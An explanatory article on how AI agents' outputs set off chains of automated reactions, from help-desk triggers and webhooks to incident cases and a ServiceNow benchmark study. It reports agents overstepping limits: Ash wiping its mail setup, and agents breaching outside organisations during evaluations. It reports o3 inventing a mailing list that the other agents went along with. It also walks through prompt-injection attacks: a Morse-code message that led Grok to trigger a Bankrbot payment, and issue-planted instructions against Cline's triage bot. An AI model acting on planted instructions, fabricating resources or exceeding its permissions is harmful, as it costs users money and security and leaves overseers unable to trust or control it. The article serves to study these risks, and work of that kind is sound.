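# Cascades when an AI agent's outputs trigger other automated systems

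## How does an agent's output set off other systems?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by acting on other software. It sends messages, writes files, changes records and calls APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. Much of the software that receives these outputs reacts automatically. For example, a changed record can trigger a rule that sends an email, and the email can trigger another rule on someone else's mail server. A cascade is a chain of such reactions, in which the agent's output triggers one automated system, whose output triggers the next.

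Help desks, build servers and stock exchanges relied on automatic reactions for decades before AI agents existed. Most of these chains are useful and routine, as when a shop's database records a shipment and the customer gets an email. More recently, the program that starts the chain may be an agent that chooses its own next step, often with nobody reading each output. Commercial agents that an event can start are newer still, and with them one agent's output may trigger another agent.

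### The basic terms

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Ordinary software around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. Programs without this loop, such as a mailbox's holiday reply or a help desk's notification rule, are plain automation rather than agents.

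An agent observes what the harness returns to it, which is usually the direct answer to its own request ("status updated", "message sent"). It sees what other systems do with its output a second or a day later only if someone has built a way to report that back.

An event is a recorded change that other software can react to, such as a new file, a new message or a new ticket status. A trigger is a rule that starts a program when a given event occurs. *How Do Trigger Work*, from the manual for the help-desk program Zammad, divides a trigger into an activator, which determines when the system checks the rule; conditions, which determine whether the rule fires; and actions, which the system then carries out. Often the event happens in one company's service and the program runs in another's. A webhook usually connects the two. This is a web request that the first service automatically sends to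 the second when the event occurs, with a payload, or block of data, that describes the event.

A hop is one link in a cascade, from an event to the next event it causes. Fan-out is the number of systems that react directly to one event. You can't infer much about a chain's fan-out from its length in hops, or the reverse. A price change on an exchange may start hundreds of programs in a single hop, while a chain of four hops may have only one system reacting at each hop.

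### The resolved ticket

A company answers its customers through a help desk, software that turns every request into a ticket, which is a record with a status, an owner and a thread of messages. An AI agent handles a ticket from a customer who wants a copy of an invoice. It attaches the invoice and marks the ticket "resolved". The status change triggers an email to the customer, who is on holiday and has switched on an automatic reply. The email triggers that reply, the reply opens a new ticket, and a second AI agent that handles incoming requests answers it. The chain has five events with four hops between them, and the first agent's work ended with the first event, the status change.

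The help desk software sends the email when the status changes. Zendesk calls this status Solved, and its manuals give the example of a trigger that notifies the customer when an agent, which there normally means a human member of staff, sets a ticket to Solved. According to Zendesk, each time a ticket is created or updated, the system checks all active triggers against it in a fixed order, and an account may have up to 7,000 of them. If a trigger fires and changes the ticket, the check starts again from the top, leaving out only the triggers that have already fired and changed the ticket. One trigger's action can therefore satisfy the condition of another that did not apply a moment earlier. For example, if one trigger adds the tag "survey" to a ticket when it is set to Solved, and another sends a questionnaire to every customer whose ticket has that tag, the agent's single change produces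 two emails, the notification and the questionnaire.

The first agent sees little of this beyond a response confirming the new status. It could look up the rules beforehand if its account allows that, but on Zendesk's Enterprise plans only staff whose roles let them manage triggers can view them. It could read the ticket's event log afterwards, but the log omits any trigger that fired without a net change to the ticket's fields. Some of the rules may also come from outside the help desk. Workato sells software that connects other companies' services, and according to its *Zendesk* page, setting up its real-time ticket trigger automatically creates a trigger in the Zendesk account. If the company uses one, the status change has a fan-out of at least two, and the agent's instructions may not mention either reaction.

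Human staff run into the same problem. Zendesk has a troubleshooting article titled "My customers are receiving email responses even when I don't add a public comment". GitLab, a software company that uses Zendesk for support, explains in its staff handbook that the full list of triggers runs whenever a ticket changes, and that each trigger's position in the list is vital. Zendesk states that ticket triggers do not work on what it calls "AI agent tickets", so the example assumes an agent that edits ordinary tickets, for instance through the API with a staff account.

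The customer's mail server then receives the email, applies the holiday rule and replies. This second hop happens on a machine outside the company, under a rule that the customer wrote and that neither the agent nor the company's administrators can look up in advance. Reid and colleagues write of failures between agents that "no single organisation's controls can reach", and this hop is also beyond such controls, even though the mail server is not an agent. The agent did not write the email and gets no copy of it, so its own records don't show the hop. Zendesk also sends its standard notices to the person who made the request and everyone in copy, so a ticket with four people in copy can reach five mailboxes, each with its own rules.

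The third hop brings the chain back to the company. The automatic reply arrives at the support address, and the help desk handles it like any other incoming mail. Depending on its settings, a help desk may attach such a message to the old ticket, but here it opens a new one. Some help desks have a loop guard, a rule that stops a system from reacting to events that it or another machine caused, but the example assumes that no such rule catches this message. The first agent could find the new ticket, since both tickets are in the same help desk. But the ticket it closed is still closed, and the new one has a different number and text ("I am away until the 14th") that doesn't mention an invoice. The agent has no reason to open the new ticket unless it searches for later tickets from the same customer.

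The new ticket is a different type of event from the status change. Zendesk lets administrators write rules for new tickets ("Created") and for modified ones ("Updated"), so the fourth hop can start rules that the first could not. One of Zendesk's standard rules emails an acknowledgement to the sender of each new ticket, and the company in the example has added another rule that starts the second agent. The fan-out here is two, and both messages go to the mailbox of a customer who is away. The second agent receives a customer message that contains no question and writes a helpful reply. It has no information that a machine wrote the message or that another agent's status change led to it, and the first agent has no information about any of these later events.

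Zendesk limits repetition by letting each trigger fire at most once per cycle, which is one full round of checks on a ticket. But the automatic reply opened a new ticket, which started a new cycle in which every trigger could fire again. The limit therefore doesn't stop a loop that passes through a customer's mailbox and returns as a new ticket.

### The channels

An agent's output can start other software through email, tickets and other channels. The other channels differ mainly in who writes the rule on the receiving side and how many receivers there can be.

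Event subscriptions and webhooks are the most general way for an agent's output to set off other systems. On GitHub, where many programmers store and review code, any system that can send a web request can start an automated workflow. GitHub's examples include Jira, which tracks tasks, PagerDuty, which alerts technicians on call, and the office chat Slack. The sender often learns little more than that the receiving service accepted the request. Cursor's *Automations*, the manual for a product that runs coding agents in the background, describes a service that gives callers more information. A caller gets back an identifier for the agent its request started and can use it to check the agent's status. Even a caller that started the agent on purpose and has its identifier may find it hard to tell when the work has finished, because some automations continue in later runs and the interface doesn't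 mark the last one. Cursor suggests checking until ten minutes have passed without a new run, but another run may still start after that.

Adding or changing a file can also set off another system. *Event trigger overview*, a manual page for Microsoft's agent-building tool Copilot Studio, lists as triggers a new file in the online storage service OneDrive, a new item in the document system SharePoint, a completed task, and a database row being added, changed or deleted. An agent saves a draft to a shared folder in the same way whether or not the new file triggers something else, and it may well get the same confirmation in both cases.

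Code repositories perhaps have the densest set of triggers. GitHub's *Triggers* lists events that can start a workflow, including a new or edited issue (a bug report or request), a label on an issue, a new or updated pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), a comment, and the completion of another workflow. Because one workflow can start another, a chain can run for several hops with no person involved. The same events can start build pipelines, which compile, test and release software. In an April 2026 statement on its recent breakdowns, GitHub explained that a single pull request can touch Git storage, mergeability checks, branch protection, GitHub Actions (the system that runs workflows), search, notifications, permissions, webhooks, APIs, background jobs, caches and databases. Most of these are internal to GitHub and don't pass the change on, but through Actions, notifications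 and webhooks it can reach programs that other people have written.

An agent's output can start systems that then do nothing. When somebody writes a comment, GitHub starts every workflow that listens for comments, and each workflow checks whether the comment begins with its own command. Workflows that find no match stop, and the records list them as skipped runs. Anyone measuring fan-out from these records would need to exclude the skipped runs, or at least say that the count includes them.

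Other ticket systems follow the same pattern as the Zendesk example. In Cursor, an agent can start when a task's status changes in the planning tool Linear, or when someone marks an incident as resolved in PagerDuty. An email can also start an agent directly, without a ticket. Microsoft's beginner training module *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio* covers a trigger that activates when a new message arrives in a monitored inbox.

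A package registry stores reusable code that other projects download. Releasing a new version of a package triggers the update-monitoring software in every project that uses both. Dependabot, GitHub's updating service, responds by opening a pull request in the project, which can trigger other systems in turn. GitHub acknowledges that Dependabot's default settings can flood a repository with pull requests. It has also introduced a default delay of three days so that maintainers and security researchers can deal with problems in a release before it gets into other people's code. The next step, installing the package, can be dangerous because it may run code. GitHub has reported many recent malware attacks that act during installation.

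GitHub's FAQ describes a small, everyday conflict between its tool for AI workflows and Dependabot. The tool generates files that pin certain components to fixed versions. Dependabot scans those files, treats the pins as ordinary dependencies and opens pull requests to update them. GitHub advises users not to merge these requests and to configure Dependabot to ignore the components. Nothing has broken, and a person who reads the advice can fix the problem in a minute. In a project where another program merges Dependabot's requests automatically, the requests would trigger that program too.

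Some programs also read public or semi-public text as commands. A GitHub workflow can start when a comment opens with a slash and a name, such as "/code-review". Cursor's agents can start when a Slack message contains a given keyword or gets a particular emoji reaction. Text can trigger these programs even if its writer meant it only for people to read. That is how Bankrbot, a trading bot, came to make a payment after Grok, another company's chatbot, posted a reply.

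The remaining channel is orders placed on an exchange. An order changes the price or the queue of offers, and other firms' trading programs react to both. The sender cannot find out which programs those are or what rules they follow. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, a security vendor's page, lists trading cascades among its scenarios for AI agents but cites no actual case.

### Agents at both ends of a link

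Until recently, an agent's output nearly always triggered a fixed rule. It can now also trigger another agent, because several large vendors sell agents that start in response to events. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs an AI agent inside the workflow system just described, with a choice of models from several companies. Copilot Studio sends an event's payload to the agent as a message, and a published agent reacts to every such event with no user present. Anthropic's scheduled tasks, formerly called routines and still in research preview, are stored instructions that its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on a schedule or in response to a web request or GitHub event. Cursor's automations start on a schedule or in response to events in GitHub, Slack, Linear, PagerDuty and other services.

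| Product | Events that can start the agent | What the agent can produce |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Issues, labels, comments, pull requests, completion of another workflow, web requests | Comments, pull requests, the start of another workflow |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | New files, changed table rows, completed tasks, incoming email | Emails, new table rows, new tasks |
| Anthropic scheduled tasks | Web requests, repository events, a timetable | Pull requests, review comments, chat messages, tickets |
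| Cursor Automations | Pull requests, comments, chat messages, task status, incidents, web requests, a timetable | Pull requests, comments, approvals, chat messages |

Many entries in the right-hand column also appear in the middle one. In one use that Anthropic suggests, a monitoring tool reports an error, and Claude Code investigates and opens a draft pull request with a fix. A draft pull request can trigger a Cursor agent, which can post a comment, and a comment can trigger a GitHub agent. Three agents from three vendors would then have acted on one error message, each as its owner configured it. No vendor reports this chain, but it follows from settings that each documents separately. The step from output to trigger is even shorter within a single vendor's products. In a Microsoft course, students build a help-desk agent that starts when a SharePoint item is created and emails an acknowledgement,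 much like the last step in the resolved-ticket example.

According to Anthropic's manual, Claude Code opens a new session for every event, so two updates to the same pull request produce two independent sessions. Anything the agent does through a user's linked accounts, including commits, pull requests, chat messages and tickets, also appears under the user's name, according to the manual. A later trigger that checks the author's name would therefore treat the agent's pull request as a person's work. Cursor also puts the user's name on pull requests from automations that run on the user's own account.

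The products also have built-in limits. GitHub's agents have read-only access by default and write through a separate, restricted step. A workflow can start only one other workflow by default. Anthropic caps the number of GitHub events per hour and drops the excess. An owner can change at least the defaults.

It is harder to say how much traffic already runs from agents to other machines, but the best public indication is a statement from GitHub. The company began expanding its capacity tenfold in October 2025, and by February 2026 it had concluded that it must plan for thirty times its current scale. It says the main driver is that software development with agents has accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025. Its graphs peak at 90 million merged pull requests and 1.4 billion commits (saved sets of changes). GitHub explains that small inefficiencies compound at that volume.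 Queues deepen, and "retries amplify traffic" when programs that got no answer send their requests again.

That is direct evidence of load, but only indirect evidence of cascades. GitHub's figures do not separate work by people, first steps by agents, and reactions to earlier automated steps. GitHub also does not blame agents for the two breakdowns that prompted the statement. One came from a fault in how it merged queued changes, and the other probably came from a botnet attack on its search system. On a smaller scale, GitHub has found that AI workflows that run on every pull request, including its own, can build up large bills unnoticed. Each step that triggers a language model costs money, even when the answer is useless.

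### Three meanings of "cascading failure"

Writers on AI agents use "cascading failure" to mean at least three different things, only one of which is a cascade as defined above.

Most commonly, "cascade" refers to a false statement passing through a series of agents or steps. *What Are Cascading Failures?*, a glossary entry by Arize, which sells monitoring tools, gives the example of an agent that reports it could not make a transfer because the account is closed. The report may be true of the account the agent looked at, but several steps earlier a lookup tool had returned the wrong account. Each step restated the error and used it as input. The entry attributes this to the lack of a type system between steps, meaning a check that rejects data of the wrong kind. This kind of cascade can happen within one team of agents, or within a single agent, without any event that starts outside software.

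Malicious instructions can also spread from one model to the next. Somebody plants text that a language model treats as an instruction, and the model's output passes it on. How easily this happens depends on how a product treats the content of an event. Copilot Studio's payload can hold both data about the event and instructions, and the agent carries out the instructions. Anthropic wraps text that arrives with a web request in a block marked as untrusted, and tells the agent not to follow instructions in it unless the owner's stored prompt says otherwise. Cursor warns that if an agent keeps notes between runs, it may store something misleading or malicious from one input and act on it in a later run.

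In a cascade, an agent's output is an event that starts other software. Nothing in the chain needs to be false or hostile. In the resolved-ticket example, the invoice and the status were right, the notice went to the right person, the automatic reply was accurate, and the help desk opened a ticket for an incoming message as it should. The chain still produced a pointless ticket, two more emails and a bill for a second agent's work. The other two kinds of trouble can start such a chain or feed it. If the first agent had closed the ticket without attaching the invoice, a false "resolved" status would have set off the same four hops. If the automatic reply had contained text written to manipulate a language model, the second agent would have read it.

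The best-known official category combines the three. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, issued a Top 10 for AI agents in December 2025. The list, which OWASP (2025) describes as the work of more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners, includes Cascading Failures as its eighth entry, ASI08. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, the entry Henderson and Nagpal wrote for OWASP's public draft, defines the category as a single error, "whether a hallucination, malicious input, corrupted tool, or compromised memory", that passes from one AI agent to another and leads to compound failures and harm across the system. Henderson and Nagpal distinguish agents from earlier language-model applications because agents plan, persist, delegate and act without a person reviewing each output. Tenable (2025), a security company, summarises the published entry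 in similar terms, as one error or false signal that spreads through linked agents and amplifies the damage.

The draft definition fits a false statement or a planted instruction better than it fits the resolved ticket. It describes an error that spreads from agent to agent, but the resolved ticket contains no error, and the help desk and customer's mail server that connect the first agent to the second are ordinary automation. Some of the scenarios that PointGuard AI lists under ASI08 come closer. In one, an orchestrating program pushes a tainted software release to every connected agent. The release event does start other software, but the harm still comes from a fault in the release. A company that used the draft definition as a checklist for the resolved ticket would look for a faulty component and find none.

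## What has happened with deployed agents so far?

The resolved ticket is an invented example, and real chains that routine rarely reach the news. The cases described in detail are stranger. In one, a chatbot's reply triggered the transfer of a six-figure sum in cryptocurrency. In another, four agents spent days looking for a list of contacts that one of them had made up. An intruder added an unwanted program to a popular coding tool after its makers had let an AI agent handle incoming bug reports. Researchers also got two agents to talk to each other for more than a week. People played a larger part in some of these chains than in others, and the records are uneven.

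### A reply that became a payment

On 4 May 2026 Bankrbot, which carries out cryptocurrency transactions for users of the social network X, reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB tokens to a wallet on Base, a blockchain network. The tokens came from a wallet assigned to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Bankrbot could therefore take a public reply from Grok's account as an instruction from the wallet's owner.

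The chain began when an X user posted a message in Morse code for Grok to translate. Grok replied in public with the plain text, which tagged Bankrbot and told it to send the tokens. Bankrbot monitored X for commands in that form and carried this one out. Both programs were doing more or less their normal jobs, translating a message and executing a well-formed command.

Before the Morse code, Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club Membership, a digital token that may also have mattered because it reportedly widened what the wallet could transfer. According to *Incident 1556* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, the attacker reportedly sent the token to the wallet. CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker found it there.

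Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said an earlier version of the agent had a fixed rule to ignore replies from Grok, so that one language model couldn't set off another. Bankr left out this simple loop guard when it rewrote the agent. 0xDeployer said Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account.

According to CryptoSlate, the tokens were worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000 at the time. The recipient reportedly sold them soon afterwards. 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20%, about $31,000 to $40,000 at those values, with DRB holders. Some reports describe the part the attacker kept as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The AI Incident Database lists the funds as "returned or converted", so the money that came back may not have been the original tokens. The return depended on the attacker's cooperation because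 neither Bankr nor xAI could cancel the transfer.

The evidence for the end of this chain is good, but it is weaker for the beginning. The transfer is on a public blockchain, where anyone can check it. The attacker's original message is gone, and CryptoSlate had to reconstruct it from other people's posts. The database entry is based on two reports, one of them from Giskard, a company that sells tests for AI systems. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* is machine-written and gives two different ranges for the loss, $150,000 to $200,000 and $155,000 to $180,000. 0xDeployer's admission about the missing rule is probably the best evidence that a reply from Grok triggered the payment, because the admission was embarrassing for Bankr.

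### A mailing list that never existed

The next case involved no attacker. AI Village is a public project in which AI agents pursue a shared goal for about two hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat that visitors can join. In early summer 2025, four agents were organising a party in San Francisco for a story they had written, aiming for 100 guests. They were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

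AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* recounts how o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list's contents, or about eight hours of running time each at two hours a day. According to AI Digest, which hosts the project's timeline, o3 reported digital fingerprints of files that didn't exist. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the project's help desk.

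Visitors told the agents several times that the list had never existed, but this made no difference for days. Each agent kept its own written memory, so a correction in the chat contradicted four sets of notes that all contained the false entry. In a later review of the year, AI Village blamed sycophantic agreement, meaning that the agents went along with whatever another agent claimed. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* gives another reason such entries last. Within one session, an agent can check a claim against the log of its own actions, but after several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it as given.

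This is only partly a cascade. The agents were already running, so the empty file didn't start any of them, and mostly a false statement passed from one model to the next. But o3's message caused Sonnet to create a file, which gave the agents something to search for. The same could happen with a wrong entry in a customer database that several agents read, even if changes to the database don't trigger anything automatically.

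There was little to reverse. The agents eventually accepted that the list had never existed, and 23 people came to the park on 18 June. The record comes from the project's organisers, who could see the chat and the files and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their agents' mistakes. The models are old, though, and the same AI Village review found that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources. I expect the first mistake in this chain to be rarer now. The spread through shared notes depends more on how people set up the agents, and a better model doesn't necessarily fix that.

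### The Cline package

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers have announced five million installations. On 21 December 2025 they added a GitHub workflow that started Anthropic's Claude to read and respond to each new issue. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine that handled it. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) likens this to letting every GitHub user run commands on that machine.

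The triage bot had no permission to publish software or change Cline's source code. But it shared a store of temporary files with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions, and that workflow held the publishing credentials. Someone who planted instructions in an issue could therefore use the bot to tamper with the store, wait for the nightly run and steal the credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it on 1 January 2026. According to his own account, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he got no substantive answer to that report or to three later attempts. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Its staff also began replacing the credentials, but they deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. They thought they had finished because npm's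 management page showed no active credentials. The next day an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold credentials that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

On 17 February somebody used the surviving credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only changes from the previous version were the version number and an added script. Because of the script, installing Cline also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent that the user hadn't asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a grith.ai blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, because one developer or build server can download a package many times.

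Cline published a clean version after about eight hours, marked the altered one as deprecated and revoked the right credential. This protected new users, but anyone who had already installed version 2.3.0 still had OpenClaw, and Rizwan gives a separate command for removing it. He rates the harm as low, as does Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs. Plate told The Hacker News (2026) that OpenClaw isn't malicious and that the script didn't start its background service. The intruder could have installed a much more harmful program. Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users and often update automatically, weren't affected because Cline's staff had replaced those credentials properly.

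This is the best-documented of the cases with an attacker. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists five reports, and Khan and Rizwan agree on the dates, the surviving credential and the added script. Neither account proves that the chain began with the triage bot. Khan found signs of tampering in nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February and calls the bot the most obvious way in, but he says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Rizwan explains how an attack through the bot would work but does not identify an issue that carried one out. The headline that LWN relayed nevertheless presents the bot as the confirmed starting point.

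Even if the bot was the way in, only parts of the chain were automatic. A new issue triggered the bot, and the altered package installed OpenClaw. In between, a person with a stolen credential decided when to use it and what to publish.

### Agents that keep answering each other

The resolved ticket suggests that two machines could answer each other endlessly. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to cause such a loop in *Agents of Chaos*. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make a handful of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord.

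The idea came from a false alarm. Judging from their messages alone, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless loop, and a worried owner shut one of them down. It later turned out that a user had stepped in every few messages to make them write more.

The researchers then made four attempts to create a real one. In the first, they asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. In the second, they asked it to keep editing a file while watching that file for changes. Ash wrote two small background programs to do this, both with no stopping condition, and reported that the setup was complete. When a user asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly listed the problems this would cause but left the two programs running. In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, which mistook its own messages for those of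 a second copy of itself. Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes.

On the fourth attempt, a researcher got Ash and Flux into a loop by telling each to respond to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange was slow, using about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) over at least nine days. Shapira and colleagues don't give the cost in money, but at ten dollars per million tokens it would be 60 cents, if the count covers everything the models read as well as what they wrote. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely, and ending the conversation would not by itself remove that job.

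A less planned chain in the same study went outside the laboratory. A researcher had asked Ash to keep a secret and then pressed it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it wiped its local mail setup, but the email stayed on the provider's server. The next day Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it, and Ash described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A stranger's agent there put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. Shapira and colleagues might never have known about this if acquaintances hadn't told them. The listing has since disappeared, and no one reported any damage from it.

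People started most of the agents' actions in this study. The agents could also wake up every half hour or at set times, but these functions were faulty, and scheduled tasks often failed to start. Chains might have been more common or longer if the scheduling had worked.

Two larger incidents also happened during tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* by the evaluation group METR (August 2026). That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* by Anadolu Agency (July 2026).

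### The November 2026 outages

In November 2026, several large American organisations had outages within a week, and some politicians and executives attributed them to AI. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with transactions on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) had failures on 17 November.

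In the Los Angeles Times' *It's not fine*, Microsoft blamed a latent defect that overwhelmed its servers under certain loads, JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, Apple blamed an internal update, and the NSA blamed scheduled maintenance. The FAA and the Transportation Department pointed to a newly installed router, but four days later the transportation secretary said the root cause still wasn't clear. He also said the FAA's new AI tool had played no role.

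The argument for AI's involvement is indirect. AI models now find software flaws much faster than people did, so organisations hurry to install fixes, called patches, before attackers can exploit the flaws. A hurried patch can break the system. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026, *A failure of implementation*) that botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages. *The Washington Sun* reported that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same. That report relies on three unnamed people, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that her outlet had not verified it.

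The growth in patching is easier to establish. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November security release addressed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. The increase makes a faulty patch more plausible, but it doesn't show that one caused any particular outage.

Administration officials said that the outages were unrelated. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that there was so far no indication of a link, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Clayton also attributed the NSA outage to a software patch, as Observer reports, and said that some systems were not coming back as expected after upgrades. Both statements can be true, because several organisations under the same pressure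 to patch quickly can each break their own systems without a fault spreading between them.

Even on Warner's account, a model reports a flaw and people then decide whether to fix it, approve the patch and install it, so this isn't a cascade in the sense used here. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors for such work on top of 3,000 of its own staff, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites. None of these accounts shows an agent starting an outage. But the people in the chain may have had the same problem as the agent in the resolved ticket. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation and not the systems the patch affects.

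### How common are such chains?

These cases can't show how often agent outputs that trigger other systems lead to harm. Estimating that would require the number of such outputs and the share that led to harm, and none of the sources has either figure. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out whether certain failures were possible, which a single example can show, and they state that they were not trying to estimate failure rates. Reid and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how agents fail together.

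The cases also skew towards deliberate interference. An attacker designed the Bankrbot payment, an intruder published the altered Cline package, and a researcher who wanted a loop gave the instructions for the nine-day conversation. These cases show what somebody can do with a chain of automated systems, but they are much weaker evidence of how often one goes wrong by accident. The mailing list and the Moltbook listing are better evidence of that, and neither did much harm.

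Much of the information comes from companies with an interest in how the incidents are described. Cline assessed the damage from its own mistake, and Bankr's developer reported how much money was returned. Endor Labs and Giskard sell products that protect or test software. Their statements may still be accurate, and Cline's account includes details that a company would rather not publish. But a count of incidents based on these accounts depends partly on which companies chose to write about them.

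Public databases also have this problem because they collect what others have published. They can also add incidents late. The AI Incident Database lists the May payment as incident 1556 and the February package compromise as incident 1680, so its editors apparently added the February incident after the May one. The total for any month may keep rising long after the month ends.

Harmless or annoying chains are probably the most under-reported. People write reports when money or data disappears, as when an agent deleted data at the software company PocketOS. A company that found a few hundred pointless tickets created by automatic replies would probably close them, change a setting and tell nobody.

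## Can an agent foresee what its action will set off?

An agent could avoid many unwanted chains if it knew in advance which systems would react to its output. The most direct tests use ServiceNow, a platform on which large organisations run IT support and other internal services. Models predicted few of the reactions without access to the rules behind them, and many more when researchers supplied the rules or let the models look them up. Such access doesn't help with rules that belong to somebody else, such as the one behind the customer's holiday reply in the resolved-ticket example.

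### What a tool's reply leaves out

As in the resolved-ticket example, a tool's confirmation covers only the agent's own request. Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* that a ServiceNow rule can run before the platform stores a change, just after, or later in the background. A background rule may not even have started when the agent gets its confirmation, so even a reply that listed every effect so far could miss later ones.

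The part of an action's effects that an agent fails to foresee can be large. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of one update that produced 88 changes in four database tables, 78 of them new entries.

Reading the tool's description beforehand doesn't help much. In the same study, the description of the tool for updating an incident lists the fields an agent may set, each with a short label such as "State of the incident". That description would be equally accurate at every company that uses the tool, but each company writes its own rules and keeps changing them. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues express this as a formula:

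s₍t+1₎ ~ P(s₍t+1₎ | sₜ, aₜ, c)

The system's next state depends on its current state, the agent's action and the configuration, meaning all the rules, workflows and permissions on one customer's system. A tool description covers the action, and the agent can look up parts of the current state, but it also needs the configuration to predict the next state.

More informative descriptions have the same limit. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes that every tool declare its type of effect. A "pure" tool only calculates, a "read" tool only retrieves information, a "write" tool makes a change that can be corrected later, and a "destructive" tool makes a change that can't be undone. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it. A tool that changes a ticket's status would presumably count as a write tool, since the status can be changed back.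 But at companies with a notification rule, as in the resolved-ticket example, the same call also causes an email to be sent, so the label would describe the tool correctly but not the full result of using it.

*Contract2Tool* (2026) infers a tool's effects by comparing the recorded state before and after a call. This can reveal effects that the documentation omits, but only if they change the recorded state. Effects inferred from one company's recordings may not hold at another.

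### The World of Workflows study

Gupta and colleagues at Skyfall AI built their test on a free developer version of ServiceNow. The system contains over 4,000 business rules, which are scripts that run when a record changes, and 55 active workflows, which are longer procedures that can span several tables. Agents act on it through 108 tools and never see the rules.

The study has 234 tasks of four types. In 50 of them, a model reads a finished series of actions and must identify which company policy was broken and which action broke it. In another 50, the model carries out a job in about 13 steps while keeping to a policy. In 67 prediction tasks, the model gets one to five actions and must list every database change that will follow. In the other 67, the model gets the database changes and must infer the actions.

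For the first two types, Gupta and colleagues tested each model under two conditions. In one, it saw only the tools' replies. In the other, it also saw an audit log with the table, column, old value and new value of each change, including changes made by hidden workflows. The model could not see the text of the rules in either condition.

One policy forbids giving a user equipment that requires a higher security clearance than the user has. Suppose a user with level 3 clearance already holds three items, and the agent has to assign two more, D and E, which both require level 3.

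1. The agent assigns D. This is allowed, and the tool reports success.
2. The user now has more than three items, so a workflow lowers the user's clearance to level 2.
3. The lower clearance triggers a second workflow, which takes away every item that requires more than level 2. On this logic the user loses D as well.
4. The agent assigns E. A moment earlier this would have been fine, but now it breaks the policy. The tool reports success again.

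Two hops separate the permitted step from the trouble it causes, and the agent has received nothing but good news.

With only the tools' replies, the four models in the policy-identification tasks (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5) found the violation in 4% to 6% of cases. With the audit log they found it in 24% to 42%. The results for jobs that the models carried out themselves were similar:

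| Model | Finished the job, replies only | Finished without a violation, replies only | Finished the job, with audit log | Finished without a violation, with audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

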